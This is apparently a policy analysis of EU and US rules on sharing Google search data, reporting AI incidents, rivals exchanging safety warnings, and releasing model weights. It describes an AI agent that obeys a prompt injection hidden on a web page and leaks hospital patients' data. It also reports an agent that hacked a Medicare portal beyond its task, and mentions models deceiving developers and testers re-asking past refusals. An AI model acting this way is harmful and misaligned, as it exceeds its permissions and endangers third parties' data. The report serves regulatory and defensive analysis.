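Google led the criticism of the draft. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan can be reversed in two hours* covers the best-known claim. The scientist, Sergei Vassilvitskii, wrote to the Commission that Google's testers had re-identified users within two hours from data treated by the proposed method. Google told journalists that it had matched some of them to sensitive details such as pregnancy. It has not published the testers' method or results.

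People outside Google were also alarmed. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik called the plan "one of the biggest risks in Europe this year", according to TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative and not in the spirit of complying*. Pujol of Brave, which runs a search engine, agreed that the draft did not protect users from re-identification. Brave could apply for the data, so its criticism is hard to dismiss as a defence of Google. But Brave also sells search results to other companies, which would need it less if they had Google's records.

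Some of the other opposition was less independent of Google. PPC Land reports that Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the consultation and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged every response on its merits.

The EDPB sent its comments in a letter on 5 May. Its chair, Talus, accepted that Article 6(11) requires Google to anonymise only the data of the person who searches. She also accepted that contracts can reduce the remaining risk, provided that the technical steps are robust and play a prominent role and that the overall risk ends up "insignificant". The board said that including AI chatbots could affect how easily someone can re-identify users. It added that its comments were not a general endorsement and that the same measures might not count as anonymisation in other circumstances. A hospital or a bank therefore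 cannot assume that using the Commission's method would make its data anonymous.

The final measures adopt the board's phrase about a prominent role. Desfontaines also says that where Google's experiments showed too much risk in the draft, the Commission enlarged the regions, raised the threshold of 50 and removed data about advertisements. So Google's tests improved the decision, even if its public claims about them went too far.

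### What the tests covered

To judge the experiments, the Commission had to decide how much risk could remain after the technical steps. It set three limits. An attacker must not have a significant chance of choosing a person and finding some of their searches with high certainty, or of choosing a random record and identifying its author. An attacker also must not be able to re-identify large numbers of users by fairly simple methods.

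The Commission found that Google had not shown that even the draft failed this standard. Google's examples were carefully selected worst cases. Google had used 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a great deal of computing power over at least two months, with none of the security controls that real recipients would face. Before applying the rare-term rule, it found about 2,400 queries in one week of European data that contained both a name and an exact address. That is very few among the billions of searches people make, but it would not reassure anyone whose query was one of them.

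The Commission's own experiments, run by two outside experts, focused on whether an attacker could work out which queries came from the same person. In one, a language model proposed 30,000 possible sets of linked queries, and the experts reviewed the five most sensitive. Many of the links were wrong, and none of the correct ones led directly to a person, but five sets are too few to give much confidence in these findings.

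In the other experiment, the attacker correctly linked queries on similar topics in as few as 10% of cases when groups contained 1,000 queries. For unrelated queries, the results were close to random guessing. This is reassuring because linking unrelated queries exposed the AOL user. However, Google found an error in the report, which gave a success rate of 20% for very similar queries in groups of 5,000 when the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission called it a clerical mistake that did not affect its findings.

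Nobody has published an independent test of the final rules. Google's two-hour claim concerns the draft, and the Commission infers that the final rules are safe partly from experiments on smaller groups. In June, Google proposed 60 days to develop a new method and 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused because the DMA gave it only six months for the whole case. Google had an obvious interest in delay, and it had taken until 8 April to give the Commission's experts working access to data they had requested on 11 February. Even so, 30 days of outside testing would have answered the most important question, which is whether users can be identified from data shared under the final rules.

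The contracts bar the companies that hold the data from trying to re-identify anyone, which will make such tests harder to arrange. The Commission can reopen the decision if independent testing reveals a problem, but someone will have to give the testers permission and a realistic sample. The testers will also need to repeat their work, because the language models an attacker could use keep getting better at linking pieces of text.

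### Whether the DMA allows weaker anonymisation than the GDPR

Google argues that "anonymised" means the same in the DMA as in the GDPR. It says that identification must be practically impossible before the data leaves Google, and that a contract cannot make up for a technical weakness. Truth on the Market's *Google Previews the Coming Tussle Between GDPR and DMA Article 6(11)* (2024) anticipated this dispute two years earlier, noting how strictly authorities had interpreted anonymisation under the GDPR.

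Several commentators who are not simply defending Google also think the GDPR's standard applies. Ribera Martínez welcomes the final changes but warns that a lower standard would let the EU create exceptions to data protection whenever another law had an important enough purpose. *Anonymous Enough to Share, Personal Enough to Police?* finds the April draft contradictory because the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, so the contracts and controls should have been unnecessary.

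The Commission denies accepting more risk, arguing that the overall risk must still be insignificant. Its approach differs from Google's in whose identity it protects and in whether it counts contracts as reducing the risk.

The Commission gives the example of a search for the footballer Kylian Mbappé. Google must hide who searched for him but can leave his name in the query. His name remains personal data, so the company that receives it must handle it under the GDPR. The records are anonymous only for the people who searched, which resolves much of the supposed contradiction.

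The law is less clear than the Commission suggests. Article 6(11) requires Google to anonymise any query data "that constitutes personal data", which seems to include Mbappé's name. The Commission relies on the DMA's preamble, which refers to protecting end users and not substantially degrading the usefulness of the data. A preamble can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Still, Google's reading would exclude every search for a singer, a politician or a local dentist from the dataset, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

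On contracts, the Commission can cite the Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. The Court held that data with the names removed is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use. A company that works in a closed environment and has its work checked by auditors has fewer such means. Under the draft joint guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR, contracts and organisational rules can likewise complement technical changes, and gatekeepers should choose the anonymisation method that keeps the data most useful.

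Talus adds the condition that the contracts must derive from a legally binding decision, which makes them more than a private promise between two companies. But neither the contract nor the audit binds someone who steals the records, so only the technical steps still protect users after a theft. A court that takes leaks seriously might therefore ask whether those steps are enough on their own, and the Commission has never claimed that they are.

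The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026) points out that users neither request nor approve the sharing of their search data, unlike people who move their own data to another service. This is a fair reason to set a high standard for anonymisation, but it does not make the sharing unlawful, because Article 6(11) relies on anonymisation rather than consent.

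The EDPB is preparing new, more general guidelines on anonymisation. It opened a consultation on them eight days before the Commission's decision, and comments closed on 30 October 2026. According to *Anonymisation, Two Ways*, the guidelines are not about Google Search and offer no easy answer to this dispute.

### Practical rules and mathematical guarantees

The thresholds of 50 users, 1,000 users and three queries are heuristics, practical rules that experts expect to work against realistic attacks. MediaLaws' *Search data privacy and the limits of heuristics* criticised the draft for relying on them. The main alternative is differential privacy, which gives a mathematical guarantee against any attacker, including one with unlimited computing power and extra information.

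Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the output of an analysis. If two datasets are identical except that one includes a particular person, the probability of any result with that person's data can be at most e^ε times its probability without it. The designer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. If ε is 1, the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 2.7.

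A system usually achieves this by adding random noise. If 5,000 people clicked on a result, Google could report 5,003 without making the data less useful to a search engine. Unusual queries are harder to share. Suppose Google's system had a 90% chance of publishing the Dingle query after the teacher typed it. With ε at 1, the system would also need at least a 33% chance of publishing the same words if she had never typed them. No sensible system would invent that sentence a third of the time, so it must nearly always leave the query out, even when she has typed it. The same applies to every query that only one person has typed, and most of the distinct queries Google receives are of this kind.

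Desfontaines, who has worked on differential privacy, therefore considers such a guarantee largely incompatible with useful search data. He is right about individual records that keep their original text. Adding noise would work much better for totals, such as the number of clicks on a popular page, but competitors need those totals least.

Without a guarantee, it is more important to define clearly what the rules should achieve and to check that they achieve it. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), which supports sharing, criticized the draft for never defining the "residual level" of risk it would accept. The final decision's three limits are an improvement, but they put no numbers on "significant probability" or "high certainty", so two competent testers could get the same result and disagree about whether Google had passed.

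### The American remedy

In the United States, Google has to share search data because it lost an antitrust case. The court found that Americans enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. On 2 September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors data about how users interact with its results, as well as parts of its search index, the catalogue of web pages it draws results from. The remedy lasts six years and excludes advertising data, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*. The EU decision doesn't cover index data but does cover how users react to advertisements.

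To qualify under the American test, a competitor has to show a plan to invest and compete in search, meet data security standards, agree to regular audits and pose no risk to national security. The test sets no fixed number of users or amount of capital. The government plaintiffs decide who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee of experts.

The judge also left the privacy method largely to that process instead of writing thresholds into his order. This gives the experts time to test several methods and change them if one fails. But users and competitors could not tell from the judgment how much of a query would remain after the privacy method was applied. The Commission's decision states its thresholds, which makes it easier to criticise.

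Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to suspend the data-sharing duties during the appeal. That request failed in May 2026, so the duties remain in force. The US and EU systems both require audits and limit who can receive the data, even though American law has no equivalent of the GDPR. Both also base the price on the cost of sharing.

### Google's appeals in Europe

Google challenged both of the Commission's July decisions at the EU's General Court in September 2026, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports. It announced the appeals on 29 September. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) adds that Google asked the court to suspend the search-data order until it rules. By early December there were no reports of a decision on that request.

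*Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's statement that it would have to share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". The objection about anonymization is a serious legal argument, but the phrase "private search history" is misleading, because competitors will receive separate queries, or at most three closely related ones, and never a person's history.

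Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google also objects to sharing data without users' knowledge and consent. The warning about irreversible harm matters for the suspension because EU judges grant one only if the case has some merit, the matter is urgent and the balance of interests favours waiting. Urgency normally means serious and irreparable harm to the company requesting the suspension. Harm to users' privacy would count mainly in the balance of interests, so Google probably also has to show that sharing would irreparably harm Google itself.

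Google had to finalise the dataset by November 2026 and must set its prices by January 2027, so the first competitors could receive records early in 2027. If the court later annulled the decision, it could order competitors to delete the files, but it could not undo a leak or erase employees' memory of the queries they had read. A suspension would further delay competitors, who have had a right to this data for almost three years but have received little they could use. The court could limit both kinds of harm by holding back only the records for a short, fixed period while Google's preparations and outside testing continue.

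## Reporting AI incidents and warning competitors

Openness rules also cover information about failures, such as an AI agent leaking data or breaking into a system. Many laws require companies to report these incidents, but a report about an unrepaired flaw can help attackers who obtain it. The people who most need a warning about an AI model often work for a rival developer, but competition law limits what rivals may tell each other.

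### Who must report what

The table lists the main EU and US duties as of early December 2026. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after the controller becomes aware; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high | Data protection authority; affected people |
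| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident at a covered organisation | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report one month after the notification | National response team or other competent authority |
| DORA, Article 19 | Major IT incident at a financial company | 4 hours after the company classifies it as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; second report 72 hours after the first; final report a month after the second | Financial supervisor |
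| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14, exploited flaw | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | National response team and ENISA |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14, severe incident | Incident that seriously affects a product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month after the 72-hour notification | National response team and ENISA |
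| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority or, for some systems, the AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the most advanced general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
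| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| US securities rule, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The public, through a securities filing |

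Two of these duties have no practical effect yet. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. Article 73 of the AI Act has formally applied since August 2026, but it has nothing to apply to until December 2027 at the earliest, because the European Union's July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Under the amendment, some Article 73 reports will go to the AI Office, mainly where one company makes both the system and the underlying model.

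Article 55 already applies. It doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, but developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accept fixed deadlines. The Commission published a reporting form that follows the Code in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

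The laws differ even more in what must be reported than in how quickly. Under GDPR, a company may have to report a lost laptop holding a few hundred customer records. California's law covers catastrophes and near-catastrophes, such as a developer losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer would probably not have to report under California's law if an agent copied a million patient records without physically harming anyone.

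### One incident, nine reports

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that people install on their laptops. The agent runs on the developer's own model, which is advanced enough to fall under Article 55. A criminal hides an instruction on a web page. Overnight, a customer's agent reads the page, uses a flaw to get into a hospital's booking portal, and posts 3,000 patients' names and appointments on a public website.

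The developer confirms what happened at 10:00 on Monday and phones the hospital at 16:00. The hospital investigates and confirms the leak at 09:00 on Tuesday. EDPB guidance allows such a short investigation before the GDPR notification period starts.

| Hours since the developer confirmed it | Latest time | Who reports | Report | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Tuesday 10:00 | Developer | Cyber Resilience Act early warning | That attackers are exploiting a flaw, and where the product is available |
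| 47 | Wednesday 09:00 | Hospital | NIS2 early warning | Whether it suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries |
| 72 | Thursday 10:00 | Developer | Cyber Resilience Act notification | The nature of the flaw, countermeasures, and how sensitive this information is |
| 95 | Friday 09:00 | Hospital | NIS2 notification | Severity, impact and technical traces of the attack |
| 95 | Friday 09:00 | Hospital | GDPR notification | Kinds and approximate numbers of people and records, likely consequences |
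| 120 | Saturday 10:00 | Developer | AI Act initial report | The chain of events and the model's part in it |

The Saturday deadline assumes that the developer has signed the Code of Practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer must then file a final report under the Cyber Resilience Act within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, and another under the Code within 60 days of resolving the incident. The hospital must file its final NIS2 report within a month of Friday's notification.

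That makes nine reports through four channels, six of them in the first week. The hospital must also tell the patients, because the leak of their medical appointments puts them at high risk, and the developer must tell affected users of its agent. If the agent had entered a bank's systems, DORA would have applied instead of NIS2. A bank that classified the incident as major at 09:00 on Tuesday would have had to report it by 13:00.

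A single form could not easily replace all nine reports, because neither the hospital nor the developer has all the information. The hospital can count the patients but can't explain why the agent followed a criminal's instruction. The developer can explain that from the agent's logs, but the logs may contain the patients' data. The AI Office needs to know the chain of events, while the GDPR requires the developer to keep no more personal data than it needs. The developer can satisfy both by keeping the record of the agent's actions and masking the names after the hospital has used them to identify the patients.

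The result also depends on whether there was an attacker. If the agent had found the portal's flaw and used it on its own initiative, there might be no malicious actor, in which case the duty to report exploited flaws would not apply. The developer would then have to decide whether the event was a severe incident affecting its product's security, which is much harder to judge by Tuesday morning.

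None of these laws clearly required the developer to phone the hospital. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to warn their users, but the hospital did not use the agent. The GDPR requires a processor to alert the controller it works for, but the developer did not work for the hospital. The hospital's deadlines start only when it learns of the leak, so without that call the patients might have waited weeks to be told.

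### How the Medicare breach reached the Australian government

Australia's government waited for weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

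OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of the company's agent runs. On 10 September, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI explained that the model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, and that it had found no evidence of access to personal information. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

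The Australian government made the Medicare breach public in late September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed, and the breach may have affected three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

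Services Australia learned of the breach after 83 days. OpenAI apparently did not know about it for up to 54 of those days, and knew for at least 29 without telling the agency. A 72-hour deadline like those in the table would have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54, because such deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. Existing law would hardly have helped. Australia's data breach rules bind the organisation that holds the personal data, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed any. California's law, which applies to OpenAI in its home state, probably did not cover a breach that injured nobody.

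A better rule would require a developer to warn the owner of any system its agent has entered, and to do so within 24 hours, copying the national response team, which is less likely to overlook an email. It would also require developers to monitor agents that can reach the internet while they run. Without required monitoring, a deadline would give companies a reason not to look for breaches. OpenAI found this breach because it searched its old records, so a regulator should punish late warnings more severely than late discoveries, at least when the company was searching in good faith.

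### Reporting a flaw that nobody has repaired

The developer in the hospital example has to tell the authorities by Tuesday morning that attackers are exploiting its agent. Every other copy of the agent probably has the same weakness. In October 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Cyber Resilience Act, more than 50 security experts published an open letter against this deadline. They argued that dozens of government agencies would have an up-to-date list of unrepaired flaws, which criminals could steal and intelligence services could misuse. They wanted companies to report only after a fix was available.

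The EU kept the 24-hour reporting deadline. As in the draft the experts criticised, the duty covers only flaws that attackers already exploit. This weakens the experts' objection, because secrecy protects less once an attacker knows the flaw. The objection still has some force, because many other attackers may not know about it.

Reporting in stages reduces the danger because the early warning can be very short, and the technical details can follow after 72 hours or with the final report, when a fix may exist. If a national response team uses its exceptional power to delay passing a report to other countries, it must immediately tell ENISA the reason for the delay and when it expects to share the report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists and criminals cannot get them through a records request.

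Security researchers follow a similar custom when they publish flaws. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting it. In 2025 it also began announcing each report within about a week, naming the product but not describing the flaw. This lets users know that an update is coming without giving attackers much information.

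These arrangements assume that someone can repair the flaw. Developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, so waiting for a complete fix could delay publication forever. For AI agents, it makes more sense to wait only for a measure that limits the damage, such as removing the agent's ability to post files to public websites. The Cyber Resilience Act allows for this, since the 14-day deadline for the final report starts once a workaround is available. Users also need to know about the workaround, because they can switch off a dangerous function long before the developer has a better model.

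The US securities rule carries the greatest risk of exposure because its reports are public from the start. It lets companies leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder their response. The Attorney General can also delay a report for up to 30 days if publishing it would create a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can extend the delay by up to 30 days and, in extraordinary cases involving national security, by up to 60 more.

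The telephone company AT&T used this power after it learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July. The delay harmed customers, who could not watch for scams that used their records. But the Justice Department decides whether secrecy is justified, and damage to a company's share price is not a valid ground. That makes the power much harder to abuse than an exception a company applies to its own products.

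Authorities and companies also need to agree on when to announce an incident. In the Medicare case, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A fixed date known to both sides, with permission to publish early if the details leaked, would have dealt with this worry.

### The EU's plan for a single reporting point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. It is separate from the AI Act amendment of July 2026, which is already in force. Under the proposal, companies would send incident reports to one EU portal run by ENISA, which would forward them to the right authorities. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the laws the portal would cover as NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU's rules on critical entities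 and electronic identification. The proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours and require reports to the authority only for breaches likely to create a high risk for people.

The separate reporting duties would remain under the portal. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that for NIS2, the proposal changes how reports are submitted but not the duty to report or what reports must contain. The hospital in the example would still need two channels, down from four, because the portal would not cover the AI Act. It could file its two Friday reports together but would still have to answer both sets of questions. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked for the portal to include the AI Act.

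Several member states opposed a central portal. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that they considered it complex and a possible risk to information systems and national security. In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden proposed an alternative in a joint *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*. The security concern resembles that of the 2023 open letter, because a portal holding everyone's incident reports would be a valuable target for attackers.

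The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their common position on 21 October 2026. The position replaces the EU portal with one entry point in each country and adds an EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* adds that it includes provisions for harmonising notifications and handling cross-border incidents. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the Omnibus is still a proposal and companies still have to meet the deadlines in the table.

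A hospital usually reports in one country, so national entry points would help it almost as much as an EU portal would. They would help an AI developer less if its agent caused harm in ten countries at once. The security argument for national entry points is also weaker because the Cyber Resilience Act already gives ENISA access to reports of exploited flaws, which are among the most dangerous reports for attackers to obtain.

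### What rival AI companies may tell each other

Official reports can take days to reach other companies and may never reach them. A hidden instruction that works on one developer's agent may work on a competitor's the same day, so the quickest protection is for the developer's security team to call the competitor's.

In April 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information between companies is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The information is usually technical, such as the signature of a malicious program or the address an attack came from, unlike prices, output and business plans. The statement does not bind courts or stop a competitor from suing. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so companies have little other official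 guidance.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators of a cyber threat, or defensive measures against one, for a cybersecurity purpose. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act expressly does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition.

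The exemption was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. Congress let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025, which ended both its antitrust and its liability protections (Mayer Brown, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, 2025). A temporary extension that November lasted until the end of January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). In February, Congress renewed the Act retroactively until 30 September (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

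Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). If the Act lapses again, sharing a technical warning would still be legal, but companies would have to fall back on the 2014 statement, and cautious lawyers might slow the calls down.

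Even when in force, the Act clearly covers only some AI risks. A prompt that makes an agent ignore its safeguards is probably a threat indicator, because the definition includes methods of defeating a security control. Evidence that a new model can help design a dangerous virus, or that it behaves differently when it detects a test, is harder to classify as a cybersecurity threat. Rival developers have good reason to warn each other about both, and Congress could make clear that the Act covers such warnings by adding serious AI safety risks to the definition.

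The EU has no equivalent exemption. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordination between companies that restrict competition. A single meeting at which one company reveals commercially sensitive plans can break this rule, even if the others only listen. NIS2 and DORA encourage organisations to share information about threats, but DORA requires them to respect competition rules when they do. A technical warning rarely restricts competition, so it is normally lawful. If an exchange does restrict competition, the companies can defend it by proving that it brings benefits that consumers share, that the restriction is indispensable to those benefits and that enough competition remains.

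The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has turned these limits into a procedure. In March 2025 it announced that its member companies, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws in models or their safeguards, threats from people who misuse models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A defined list and an intermediary make it less likely that engineers discussing an attack will go on to discuss upcoming product launches.

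Sharing warnings only among Forum members also creates a competition problem. If only the largest developers hear about a new attack, a small company's assistant stays vulnerable, and its larger rivals can point to its poor security. The Forum should therefore pass urgent technical warnings to developers outside it, or to a response team that can do so. Each member should also decide for itself how to respond. Members can warn each other about accounts that copy models through their outputs, for example, but jointly refusing a customer could amount to a boycott.

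### Warning a rival and agreeing to wait

Suppose the developer in the hospital example writes to a competitor: "Hidden text on web pages can make agents post private files. Here are the pattern and the filter that stopped it." This is a warning, and the competitor decides alone whether to install the filter, withdraw its agent or do nothing.

Now suppose the developer writes to a competitor, "We'll hold back our new agent until March if you hold back yours." If the competitor agrees, customers lose the choice between two products for several months, and neither company has to fear that the other will launch first. Agreements to limit what companies sell, or when, are among the most serious infringements of both American and European competition law, and a good motive is not enough to justify them.

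Courts and authorities have dealt with similar agreements in other industries. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing, among other things, to delay the installation of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' technical cooperation, such as common standards for the filler neck of the tank.

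In those cases the agreement held back a safer or cleaner product, whereas AI companies might agree to hold back a dangerous one. In Europe, that difference could support the argument that consumers benefit. But American courts have been sceptical of the idea that competition itself is unsafe. In a 1978 US Supreme Court case, an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers competing on price would do dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law.

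A developer that tells competitors "We are postponing our launch to March because of this flaw" gives a legitimate warning about the flaw, but it also lets them know how long they can wait without losing ground. The developer can leave out the date and describe how severe the flaw is. If customers need to know about the delay, it can announce the date publicly, provided the announcement is not a disguised offer to competitors.

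Developers that want to go further can consult competition authorities first. The US Justice Department issues business review letters on whether it would challenge a planned arrangement, and the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. Developers are most likely to get a favorable response to a narrow plan, such as a shared test for dangerous capabilities that leaves each company to decide what to do with the result.

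If the danger is serious enough that every developer should wait, a government can order the delay. Companies that obey the order are not making an agreement with each other, and the order also binds competitors that would have refused to agree. American antitrust law generally lets rivals lobby together for such an order, even though it would forbid them to agree on the same delay among themselves.

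## Releasing AI models openly or restricting them

A developer that discovers a danger in its model can retrain the model or switch it off, as long as the model runs only on servers the developer controls. The developer loses that control once it publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters). Neither EU nor US law requires developers to publish weights, so the decision mostly involves weighing the policy aims of competition, research and outside scrutiny against that of controlling dangerous models, and seldom involves a conflict between two duties.

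### What a developer gives up by publishing

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, adapt it to medical notes and keep patients' data in the building. The developer cannot later change or discontinue the hospital's copy. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists these benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, but also notes that the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or repair a weak safeguard. Even if the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, people who have the weights can often train the refusals out.

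AISI also measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. A long run on the network cost about $85 with the older closed models and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which was less capable on that test.

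The simulated networks had no defenders. Closed models improved sharply in April 2026, so the gap may have widened since. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

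Keeping a model closed therefore gives defenders some time to prepare, probably months rather than years. AISI tested only hacking, so its figures do not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

### Which duties the AI Act lifts

The AI Act rewards openness without requiring it. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act exempts open-source models from these duties because anyone can already inspect much of what the documents would describe. Providers of open-source models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, since published weights reveal little about the training data.

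A downloadable model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if the provider publishes its parameters, architecture and information on use, and does not charge for it, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* adds that a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies above a certain number of users to get a further licence. Meta's Llama licences include such a threshold.

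The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of these models, including open-source ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security. Letting people inspect a model can replace paperwork, but it does not stop a criminal from using the model. The provider can also do little after release, and the Act's preamble gives a similar reason for requiring early notice of planned open-source releases.

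This puts the checks where they can still work. The computing threshold is a rough guide to danger, though, because a developer can train a fairly small model on a stronger model's answers and make it more capable than its computing total suggests. The rules on modification also leave a gap. CADE reports that a company that modifies a model may become its provider, particularly if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, but removing a model's safeguards typically takes a tiny fraction of that.

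The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### Protecting weights that may become public

Article 55 of the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commits signatories to protect the model, and the buildings and machines that hold it, to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft (ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*). A developer must specify which attackers it is defending against, including its own staff. It must also track where the weights are stored, encrypt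 them, limit which people and software can reach them, and have its defences tested. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

A developer that plans to release its weights openly also has to follow these rules until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The rules still matter because if someone steals the weights before the planned release, the developer loses its last chance to find a danger and cancel the release.

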